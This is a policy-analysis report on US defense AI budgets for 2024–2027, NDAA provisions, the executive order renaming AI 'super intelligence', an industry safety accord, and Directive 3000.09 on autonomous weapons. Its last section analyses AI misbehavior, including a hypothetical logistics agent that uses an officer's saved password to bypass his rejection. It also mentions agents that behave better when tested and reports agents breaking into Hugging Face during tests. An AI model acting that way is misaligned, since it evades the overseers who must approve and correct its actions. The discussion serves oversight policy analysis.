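Most of the known AI provisions in the two chambers' bills concern technology that already exists. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 4, included a framework for deploying new models quickly. A print from the committee also lists an update of policy on autonomous systems. The Senate committee's version, approved on June 12, calls for a Department-wide system for using AI agents. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With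 Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that it would also let the Department create a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. Such a command would be a far bigger organizational change than a steering committee, but the case for it is based on drones and similar machines, not AGI.

The Senate had not begun debating its bill by late July. A vote to start debate failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, as Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. Senators have filed amendments, including one on AI security risks that the Congressional Record lists as awaiting action. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the spending bill, still cites the NDAA by its Senate number, S. 4784. No agreed final text appears to be public in December 2026. That is late but not alarming, since the previous NDAA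 became law on December 18.

None of the AI provisions that MeriTalk or Basumallik and colleagues highlight in either bill would extend the steering committee or give it staff. The committee is required to produce only one report, and it will end on December 31, 2027, unless the final text or a later law extends it before then.

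## What defense AI budgets show about expectations

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI but gave the planners no separate funding. Budget requests are another sign of what officials expect, since programs compete for money. For fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the Department requested about $1.8 billion a year for AI. For 2026, it announced $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. For 2027, it requested $46.0 billion for AI computing, the first item big enough to suggest that officials expect AI to do far more than it does now. As of late 2026, Congress had not approved that money.

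### From plan to money

The armed services begin planning their budgets about two years before a fiscal year starts on October 1. The defense secretary's staff and the White House budget office then revise the proposals, and the president normally sends the request to Congress in February. The fiscal 2024 request went to Congress in March 2023, so the services had drafted most of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it can't show how officials reacted to language models.

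For fiscal year 2025, the Department requested $371.8 million for one of CDAO's prototype programs and forecast about $379 million to $393 million for each year from 2026 to 2029, according to HigherGov's budget-data page *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*. That rise of less than 6 percent in four years might not cover inflation. Officials who expected AI to transform the Department's work by 2029 would presumably have planned for more, though later-year figures are often placeholders and this was one program in one office. Two years after making the forecast, the Department requested more than 100 times as much for computing.

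The type of funding is also evidence of what officials expect. Research money pays for development, testing and prototypes, while procurement money buys finished equipment in quantity. Officials who expected a breakthrough they couldn't buy yet would fund research or things any future model would need, such as computing. A large purchase of drones suggests that officials think today's technology is ready for wide use.

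Congress usually decides on requests through yearly appropriations, which the Department calls discretionary money. In 2025 and 2026 the administration also relied on money from reconciliation, which the Department calls mandatory. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority, so one party can act alone.

### Four years of requests

The Pentagon's 2025 budget request included $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for a project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, the same amounts as in the plan for 2024 (C4ISRNET, 2024). Mike McCord, then the Pentagon's chief financial officer, said that AI was part of "so many things" that a detailed breakdown was hard to produce.

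The $13.4 billion for 2026 comes from the Department of Defense's June 2025 slides, *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). In July, the Department of Defense (2025) published a longer book with the same title, which describes AI as "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system" and gives no total for AI spending. The 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

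| Fiscal year | Request published | AI | Autonomous systems | What the totals count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | March 2023 | About $1.8 billion | No separate total | AI programs, without the project to link sensors and weapons |
| 2025 | March 2024 | $1.8 billion | No separate total | The same as in 2024 |
| 2026 | June 2025 | No total | $13.4 billion | Vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and supporting software; includes reconciliation money |
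| 2027 | April 2026 | $58.5 billion | $54.0 billion | Under AI, also computing and command networks; under autonomy, also logistics and personnel; most of both depends on reconciliation |

The 2025 and 2027 totals in the AI column count different things, so the more than thirtyfold rise from $1.8 billion to $58.5 billion is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2027 total includes $46.0 billion for computing, $2.3 billion for command systems such as Maven, $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing platforms and workflows, and $2.2 billion for AI research. The last two items are the closest match for the 2025 total. Together they come to $9.0 billion, five times the 2025 figure, though officials probably didn't count the same way in both years.

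### What the $13.4 billion buys

The 2026 figure is a total of many budget lines, although MeriTalk described it as a separate line for autonomy and AI systems. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) found that only 62 of those lines were for procurement. According to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, a senior defense official told reporters that this was the first year the budget had put autonomy "in its own section", but many of the programs in that section already existed.

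According to MeriTalk's breakdown, $9.4 billion was for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Together, these vehicles account for about $12.0 billion, or 90 percent of the total. Another $1.2 billion was for supporting software and connecting different systems.

MeriTalk also mentions $200 million "specifically for AI and automation technology", which would be about 1.5 percent of the $13.4 billion. The other parts add up to $13.24 billion, or $13.44 billion with this sum, so it seems to belong to the total, although rounding could also explain the gap. But MeriTalk lists it beside $150 million for replacing old business systems, and links both to the Department's efforts to pass a financial audit. The $200 million may therefore be for accounting software, in which case none of the $13.4 billion is labeled "AI".

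The 1.5 percent figure is a poor measure of how much AI the money buys, because "autonomous and remotely operated" covers aircraft that may need very different amounts of it. The request had $789.4 million for the Air Force's robot wingmen, according to Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025). These aircraft are meant to fly with crewed fighters, so they need software that can react to other aircraft, and the Department pays for much of that software as part of the aircraft. The Navy's Triton surveillance drone, which would get $376.4 million, mostly for upgrades, has a crew on the ground and may need much less.

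The breakdown shows that the money mostly bought vehicles for existing missions, such as watching ships, refueling fighters and hunting for mines. A robot wingman could change air combat considerably if it worked well and cost little. Still, a planner could have justified nearly all of the 2026 total while expecting only better versions of the software then available.

### Drones in the 2027 request

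The $54.0 billion for 2027 has nearly the same description as the previous year's $13.4 billion, so autonomy funding would roughly quadruple. Most of the increase comes from Drone Dominance, Hegseth's plan to buy cheap drones in very large numbers. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides its $53.6 billion into five parts:

| Part of Drone Dominance | Request | Main contents |
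|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed systems for air, land and sea |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, containers and transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and interfaces that let machines work together |
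| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy, the part that depends most on AI, accounts for about 8 percent of the plan. The Department would spend three times as much on logistics. It would also pay for staff to operate the drones, which suggests that it didn't expect them to work without people any time soon.

Press reports gave several other totals. Removing counter-drone work from the $53.6 billion leaves $39.2 billion, and adding other autonomous programs produces the $54.0 billion in the table. Totals of about $75 billion also include all the counter-drone work. Jay Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the request the largest investment in drone warfare in American history and said that "manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The term refers to crews and machines fighting together,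 which had been the aim of the robot wingman programs for years.

Most of the money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small organization that tests drones with special operations forces. The group had $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026 and would get $54.6 billion the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). An increase of about 240 times in one year is good evidence of urgency, but it is also a reason to doubt that the group could spend the money well.

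### Computing in the 2027 request

The Department calls its $46.0 billion computing plan the AI Arsenal. It would have three levels: a central core for training models, regional centers located with the combatant commands, and computers in containers for units in the field. The intelligence agencies would also use it. Officials wrote that the Department had been buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of AI chips as needs arose, which wasted money.

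Budget documents detail part of the plan. They include $29.5 billion to build data centers that meet the standards for highly classified work and fill them with a first fleet of AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Another document lists $4.2 billion to procure AI infrastructure but doesn't name the agency that would spend it, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* notes. The $46.0 billion probably already includes both sums.

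The $46.0 billion request comes to about $15,000 for each of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil. That is far more than it costs to give office workers a chatbot, even over several years, so officials must have expected heavier uses, such as running large numbers of agents, constantly analyzing sensor data, or training models on classified information.

Buying so many AI chips at once makes sense mainly if the Department expects to need them soon. Chips become outdated within a few years, so those bought in 2027 would be far behind the best available by the early 2030s. The buildings and power supplies will last much longer, so officials who expected slow progress could have built those first and bought most of the chips later.

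### What Congress approved

The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Department $153.3 billion, of which it assigned $1.8 billion to fiscal year 2025 and $151.5 billion to 2026. The 2026 request was based on receiving only $113.3 billion for that year. Together with regular appropriations, the law brought the Department's 2026 budget to just over $1 trillion.

The Department doesn't seem to have published a total for AI in that budget, but some programs clearly relied on the reconciliation law. The 2026 request for small and medium underwater vehicles included $137.2 million in reconciliation money and only $4.8 million in the regular budget, according to Defense One (2025).

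The 2027 request again relied on reconciliation, this time on a larger scale. A new bill giving the Department $350 billion would provide all $46.0 billion for computing and $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion for autonomy. If the bill failed and Congress added no money elsewhere, the AI total would drop from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion.

Leading Republicans objected. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in June that another reconciliation bill with defense money was "not an option". The House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and included $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the proposed mandatory spending into its regular bill. It provided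 $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The article lists missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions as examples of the programs the committee moved. It doesn't list AI computing, though the list may be incomplete.

In mid-October the Department was running on stopgap funding and had no final appropriations for 2027. Hegseth said he would pursue at least $350 billion through reconciliation "regardless of what happens in the midterms", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). After the elections, with Democrats about to take control, President Trump urged the Senate to pass the bill immediately. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately'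 On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* described its prospects as tenuous.

### Relying on private investment

Even $46.0 billion, which the Department described as a multi-year investment, is modest by the technology industry's standards. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than that on capital equipment in 2025 alone, much of it for data centers. The $1.8 billion the Department requested for all AI in 2025 was a small fraction of what each company spent.

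Officials can expect a lot from AI and still budget little for it. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but a laboratory can spread that cost over millions of customers, and the Pentagon needs to pay only for its own use. Its 2025 contracts with four laboratories were capped at $200 million each. An official who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2028 might sensibly let private investors pay to develop it and buy access afterwards. Officials wrote in the 2026 budget book that making use of private innovation and investment was "paramount".

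This approach depends on companies being willing to sell on terms the Department accepts, and on having secure places to run what they sell. The dispute with Anthropic showed that the two sides can fail to agree on terms. The AI Arsenal mainly addresses the need for secure facilities, because government-owned data centers could run a commercial model on secret data without relying on a company's own facilities. The Department would still have to get a model from a company or train its own. The plan for a training core leaves the second option open, but adapting commercial models to classified data would also require such a core.

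The plan also keeps some of the reliance on industry. It includes contractor-owned facilities and extra commercial capacity for periods of high demand.

### Scoring the four years

Planners who expected transformative AI would probably buy a lot of computing power, because a model that can do the work of a headquarters is worth running at large scale. They would also build secure data centers, set aside money to protect the models from theft, and fund some contingency planning, such as war games about a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a reserve to exploit one. Planners who expected better autonomy in existing missions would buy vehicles, munitions, counter-drone systems and training for operators.

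| Fiscal year | Computing and secure data centers | Model security | Contingency planning for AI | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No large sum | No separate sum | No separate sum | Incremental |
| 2025 | No large sum | No separate sum | No separate sum | Incremental |
| 2026 | No total | Work on weaknesses in AI systems appears under cyber programs, with no sum | No separate sum | Incremental, with more autonomy |
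| 2027 | $46.0 billion | Hardened buildings, but no separate sum for protecting models | No separate sum | Mixed |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence, because the Department could rely on private investment and the planning began early. The 2026 score is stronger evidence, because by June 2025 the Department had started to sign contracts with frontier laboratories, and it still chose to give a separate total for autonomy but not for AI.

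The computing request is the strongest sign in any public budget that officials were preparing for much more capable AI. But more computing would be useful under nearly any forecast, and officials justified the request by pointing to waste in existing purchases. The absence of items such as war games is evidence that the Department did not expect a sudden jump in AI capability, because war games cost very little next to a data center and it could easily have paid for some.

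Another $500 million for Hegseth's pace-setting projects fits the incremental pattern. It would help automate cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

### How budgets can mislead

Some of the relevant money is secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which would "accelerate disruptive capabilities", but the details are classified. The money could pay for contingency planning, a weapon, or something no published strategy mentions. This item is larger than the whole AI request for 2025, so the 2027 score could change if the details became public. The intelligence agencies also have large classified budgets.

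Totals also depend on what counts as AI. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, an analysis for contractors, searched the 2025 request for keywords and found $20.9 billion in programs related to AI and machine learning, more than 11 times the official figure for that year. A keyword search counts a whole program even if AI is only a small part of it, while the official figure probably leaves out a lot of software inside weapons. Deltek's total was $2.4 billion below the amount enacted for 2023, so by that measure AI spending fell while language models were becoming famous.

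The planning delay seriously limits what the early requests show about officials' expectations, but it matters less for the 2027 request. Hegseth promised to expand computing in January 2026, and the request followed in April. Reconciliation made this possible by letting the administration add a large sum late, without waiting for the services' two-year cycle. Still, officials had probably settled the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, so it is weak evidence of how they reacted to that model.

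Reconciliation also weakens the main reason for trusting budgets. The $350 billion would come on top of the regular budget, so officials could ask for data centers without giving up any ships. They also had political reasons to ask for a lot. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides for the 2027 request, promoted the department's research and procurement spending as a source of "hundreds of thousands of jobs". The largest part of the drone plan is titled "industrial demand signal", which makes clear that officials also wanted to persuade companies to build factories.

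A remark by Emil Michael is therefore better evidence of priorities than the totals, because it describes a trade-off in favor of drones. He said in June that if the bill failed, the Department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). He does not appear to have said anything similar about data centers.

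The fiscal year 2028 request, due in February 2027, could show how much officials want the computing. If they move it into the regular budget, it will have to compete for money with submarines and fighters.

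## "Super intelligence" as an official term

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence," keeping the same legal definition. In the budget request due in February 2027, the administration will therefore probably ask Congress for money for "super intelligence" and hardly mention AI. Readers who don't know about the order might take the change from the previous request as evidence that the Pentagon has begun planning for machines more capable than people.

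### What the word meant before

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" widely known with his 2014 book of that name. He used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. This excludes a chess program, which beats every human player but can only play chess, and an AGI that only matches people. But Bostrom also counted systems that think like people but much faster, and large groups of lesser minds that together outperform any existing organization. On his account, an AGI that its owner could speed up or copy a million times might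 become superintelligent soon after it appeared.

Everyday usage is similar. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains superintelligence as the stage after AGI, when machines would surpass people in every domain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the word in this sense in a September 2026 bill to ban artificial superintelligence that people can't control, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?*

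### Where the new name came from

Trump first raised the change on September 19, when he invited his followers on social media to vote on a new name. His suggestions included "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" from then on.

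That same day, an official at the State Department bureau that handles the UN told its staff to change every reference to AI in their documents and positions to "super intelligence", according to Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'*. The instruction came a week before the order and changed only the wording of the bureau's positions.

The White House did give capability as a reason for the name. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a fact sheet saying that the name conveys "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", which refers to the models of 2026, not later ones. Public opinion may have mattered more. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71 percent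 of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

### The text of Executive Order 14434

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Hindustan Times printed in full, explains its purpose in Section 1. Trump wrote that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that, as they improve, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". He also referred to their "transformative capabilities", but his examples are of people using AI to be more inventive in science, medicine and other fields, and the section does not describe a machine that outperforms people.

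Section 2 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Section 1 states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

The order covers only "non-statutory documents", and agencies don't have to alter existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. Hegseth's January strategy can therefore remain "AI-first", although the office that carries it out now describes its mission as enabling an "SI-First" military.

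Section 3 defines super intelligence as anything that meets the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition does not depend on a system's capability, so since September 29 the executive branch's definition of super intelligence has included a program that labels frames of drone video "truck" or "no truck".

The definition may be temporary. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new one for Congress to enact that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal. A definition limited to systems that do more than automate single tasks might exclude the truck program, and would make the official term depend on capability for the first time. It would still be much less demanding than Bostrom's, since the chatbots of 2026 could probably meet it.

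### The new term in the armed services

The Navy issued its instructions in the week of October 23. Simkins (2026) reported in *A 'super' rebrand* that they cover strategic assessments, war-game documents and reports to Congress. Senior commands had 30 days to check their websites and presentations. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the policy describes modern systems as going beyond traditional definitions of AI, but then defines them with the statutory definition of AI.

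The Marine Corps followed with a message on October 23. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, relaying a report by Military.com, says the message uses the statutory definition of the term and leaves the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use unchanged. This suggests the Marines did not expect a new kind of machine, since the rules on responsible use would have been among the first to need revision.

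CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. The office got a new logo and moved its website to www.si.mil, but the Department said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". The office's head, Cameron Stanley, described a much bigger change, saying that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain".

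The office's work is more ordinary than its name suggests. One of its main programs is the War Data Platform, formerly Advana. In July the Department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for the platform, covering data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

"Sovereign" is the only word in Stanley's statement that the order doesn't explain. It probably means AI under American control, perhaps on the government's own computers. That reading would fit both the dispute with Anthropic and the request for $46.0 billion in computing. If so, he was describing who would control the AI rather than how capable it would be. "Decisive military superiority" is an ambition for the armed forces that officials could hold under almost any forecast for AI.

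The order required the Department to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in the office's name, which would have produced a Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office. The Department also dropped "Digital", although much of the office's work is still on data and networks. That may show a shift in priorities toward AI, or only a preference for a shorter name. The Pentagon publishes less about the office than it did about CDAO. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more.

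### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, so the government was accepting its safety promises while excluding it from military contracts.

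Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that these controls work, and a board committee would oversee both. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

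On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It must consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

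The Force has published little in its first two months, and its first report is due around February 1, 2027. The Justice Department has set up its own task force as the main point of contact, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The clearest progress is on the accord. Company representatives met government officials around the start of December and agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The White House said the companies wanted the accord's independent overseers to begin meeting by January 31, 2027.

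### Applying the five tests

| Test | Executive Order 14434 | White House Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | No end date; 60 days to propose a definition | No end date; first steps due by January 2027 | 120 days for the first report |
| Abilities described | Helping people to invent and create | Hacking, and biological and chemical threats | None specified |
| Planning for a sudden jump | None | Monitoring during training, with no trigger for action | None announced |
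| Money or authority | Binds agencies in their choice of words | Voluntary | Reports to the president; no known budget |
| If AGI arrived | The instruction would still work | The controls would matter more | Coordination would matter more |

The order does worst on funding, since the only expense it assigns is the cost of its own publication, which the White House science office has to pay. The last test also provides no evidence of a capability assumption, because agencies could follow a rule about vocabulary regardless of what machines could do. Apart from the request for a new definition, the order would need no changes if AI research stopped tomorrow, so it contains no such assumption.

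### Whether the new bodies reflect real expectations

A defender of the administration could reply that the vocabulary is a distraction. In one week, the president got six companies to promise outside audits and then put the head of the intelligence community in charge of AI policy. He has also said repeatedly that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Researchers use nearly the same comparison to define transformative AI, so on its face his claim is stronger than any in the Pentagon's strategies.

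Trump's comparison seems to express a sincere belief that AI will have enormous economic effects. But he gave no date, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* records that he attributed the view to what "many say" when he announced the Force. Steam engines transformed the economy without being intelligent, and someone could predict that the models of 2026 will do the same, if enough businesses adopt them, without expecting a machine to surpass people.

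The accord is better evidence because it requires the companies to act. They agreed to monitor their models during training, whereas the framework under the June order concentrates on the weeks before release. The signatories therefore assumed that a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company used it. By September, OpenAI's agents had already caused such harm by breaking into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The accord thus responds to dangers already seen, and any company that expected more capable models would have a further reason to sign. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's second title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which describes the contents better.

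Trump decided to create a body to coordinate AI policy before the government adopted the new term. He announced an "AI Force" the weekend before his UN speech, while he was still polling his followers on what to call the technology.

On balance, the accord and the Force show that the White House took AI more seriously in the fall of 2026 than it had in January. The evidence is the controls and deadlines, which would be just as informative if the documents still said "artificial intelligence". Neither the accord nor the Force shows that officials expect AGI by any particular date, though the Force's report could if it includes a forecast.

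### Why counting words no longer works

Before September 2026, "superintelligence" was rare in government documents, so its use was informative. None of the intelligence community's annual threat assessments from 2024 to 2026 contains it, which helped to show how little they claimed about future AI. The term will appear nearly everywhere in later documents. For example, the 2026 assessment states that China aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. If the 2027 assessment repeats that judgment and follows the order, it will state that China aims to lead the world in super intelligence by 2030. A reader unaware of the order would take this for an alarming new forecast.

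Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the Air Force's equipment, has already produced a document of this kind. Its Data and Super Intelligence Strategy directs staff to standardize data, reuse existing tools and train the workforce, much as the Pentagon's 2023 strategy did. The companion implementation plan uses the new term in its title but is dated September 1, four weeks before the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Someone probably changed the wording after the text was finished. The command's data and super intelligence officer, Demica Reeves, said that "you literally cannot have SI without good data". She meant that ordinary AI needs accurate records, and was not proposing a theory of how to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

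Searches can also miss relevant texts. The order doesn't mention "artificial general intelligence", but a cautious official might avoid any phrase that begins with a banned word, so the absence of AGI from a text is weaker evidence than it was before the order. Officials who want to warn about machines beyond human ability have also lost the usual word for them. Spelling helps only a little in distinguishing the two meanings. The government writes "super intelligence" as two words and most researchers write it as one, but UA.News has already used the one-word spelling for the government's term in its headline *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

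Definitions in bills and descriptions of ability remain useful evidence. Congress and the courts can keep using the older terms, so a bill's definition of AGI still means what its drafters intended. A description such as "exceeds human experts at planning a campaign" means the same thing whatever the technology is called, and so does an order that makes sense only if the machine has that ability. Agencies are updating their websites, so readers should also compare new texts with dated copies of old ones.

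The steering committee's report on AGI should be an early test of whether the Department will distinguish AGI from the AI already running on its office computers, which is now officially called "super intelligence." The Department could use and define "artificial general intelligence" in the report, because Congress wrote the term into the law requiring the report and the Navy's instructions allow statutes to keep their wording.

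## What the documents say about AI that fails or acts beyond its instructions

Officials who expect AI to become very capable and to work with little supervision have reason to plan for its misbehavior as well as its use. Rules about misbehavior can therefore be evidence of what they expect, depending on the kind of misbehavior. Officials could write a rule about breakdowns without any view of AI's future, because every machine breaks down sometimes.

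Suppose an AI agent keeps an army brigade supplied with fuel. It might misread a report and order the same fuel twice, which is an error because the agent is trying to do its job but does it badly. The brigade's armed drone might attack a truck outside the area its commander assigned, which is a case of a weapon acting outside its limits. Or an officer might reject the agent's fuel order, and the agent might use the officer's saved password to approve the order itself. Its operators wanted it to keep the tanks full, but they never gave it the goal of getting around the officer.

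Only the password case requires much ability, because the agent has to work out what is blocking it, find a way past and take several steps without help. A rule for such cases would be good evidence that officials expected capable agents. The lack of a rule is weaker evidence that they didn't, since they may expect such agents and leave the companies that train them to control them.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

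The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. Hicks approved it in January 2023, nine months before she released the AI strategy. It replaced a version that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

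The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires most of them to pass two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development. The same group, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research, reviews it again before troops can use it. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request operator input. They also require proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as an operator-supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

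These rules deal thoroughly with errors and with weapons that act outside their limits. The directive counts any inability "to perform as intended or designed" as a failure, and lists causes that include human error, jamming, coding mistakes and enemy hacking. The list had hardly changed from the 2012 original, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted that year. Like the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive mainly aims to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to target.

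The list of causes is open-ended, so a weapon that attacked the wrong people in pursuit of its own goal would count as a failure. But none of the listed causes describes a machine that functions well while pursuing the wrong goal. The closest provision is an instruction for testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". That would help more with a drone swarm that does something odd when its members interact than with an agent that could recognize a test and behave better during it.

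The larger gap is in the directive's scope. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the fuel agent or an agent that breaks into computer networks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Meeting those objections would have made the rules on weapons stricter without extending them to the fuel agent.

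### An overdue revision

At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the Department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran. His examples were machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. He wanted rules that recognize different levels of risk and are updated more often. His argument was about weapons that need more freedom to act, and he gave no example of a weapon acting beyond its instructions.

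The Joint Staff had gone further in April, when it revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Few unclassified Pentagon documents assume as much about autonomy. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and notes the need for ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which describes current practice and doesn't rule out a different plan for later.

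In his June 5 memorandum on AI in national security, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Department does not appear to have published an update by December, three months after the deadline. Most of the outside debate has been about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recommends updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That change would bring some battle-management agents under the directive, but still not the fuel agent.

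NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. This is a little harsh, because the directive requires rigorous tests of AI in weapons but leaves the methods to CDAO.

Trump's memorandum comes closer to addressing the problem of an agent's goals. It requires all AI in national security to be "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Both requirements would apply to the fuel agent, and agencies must prioritize research on steerability and controllability.

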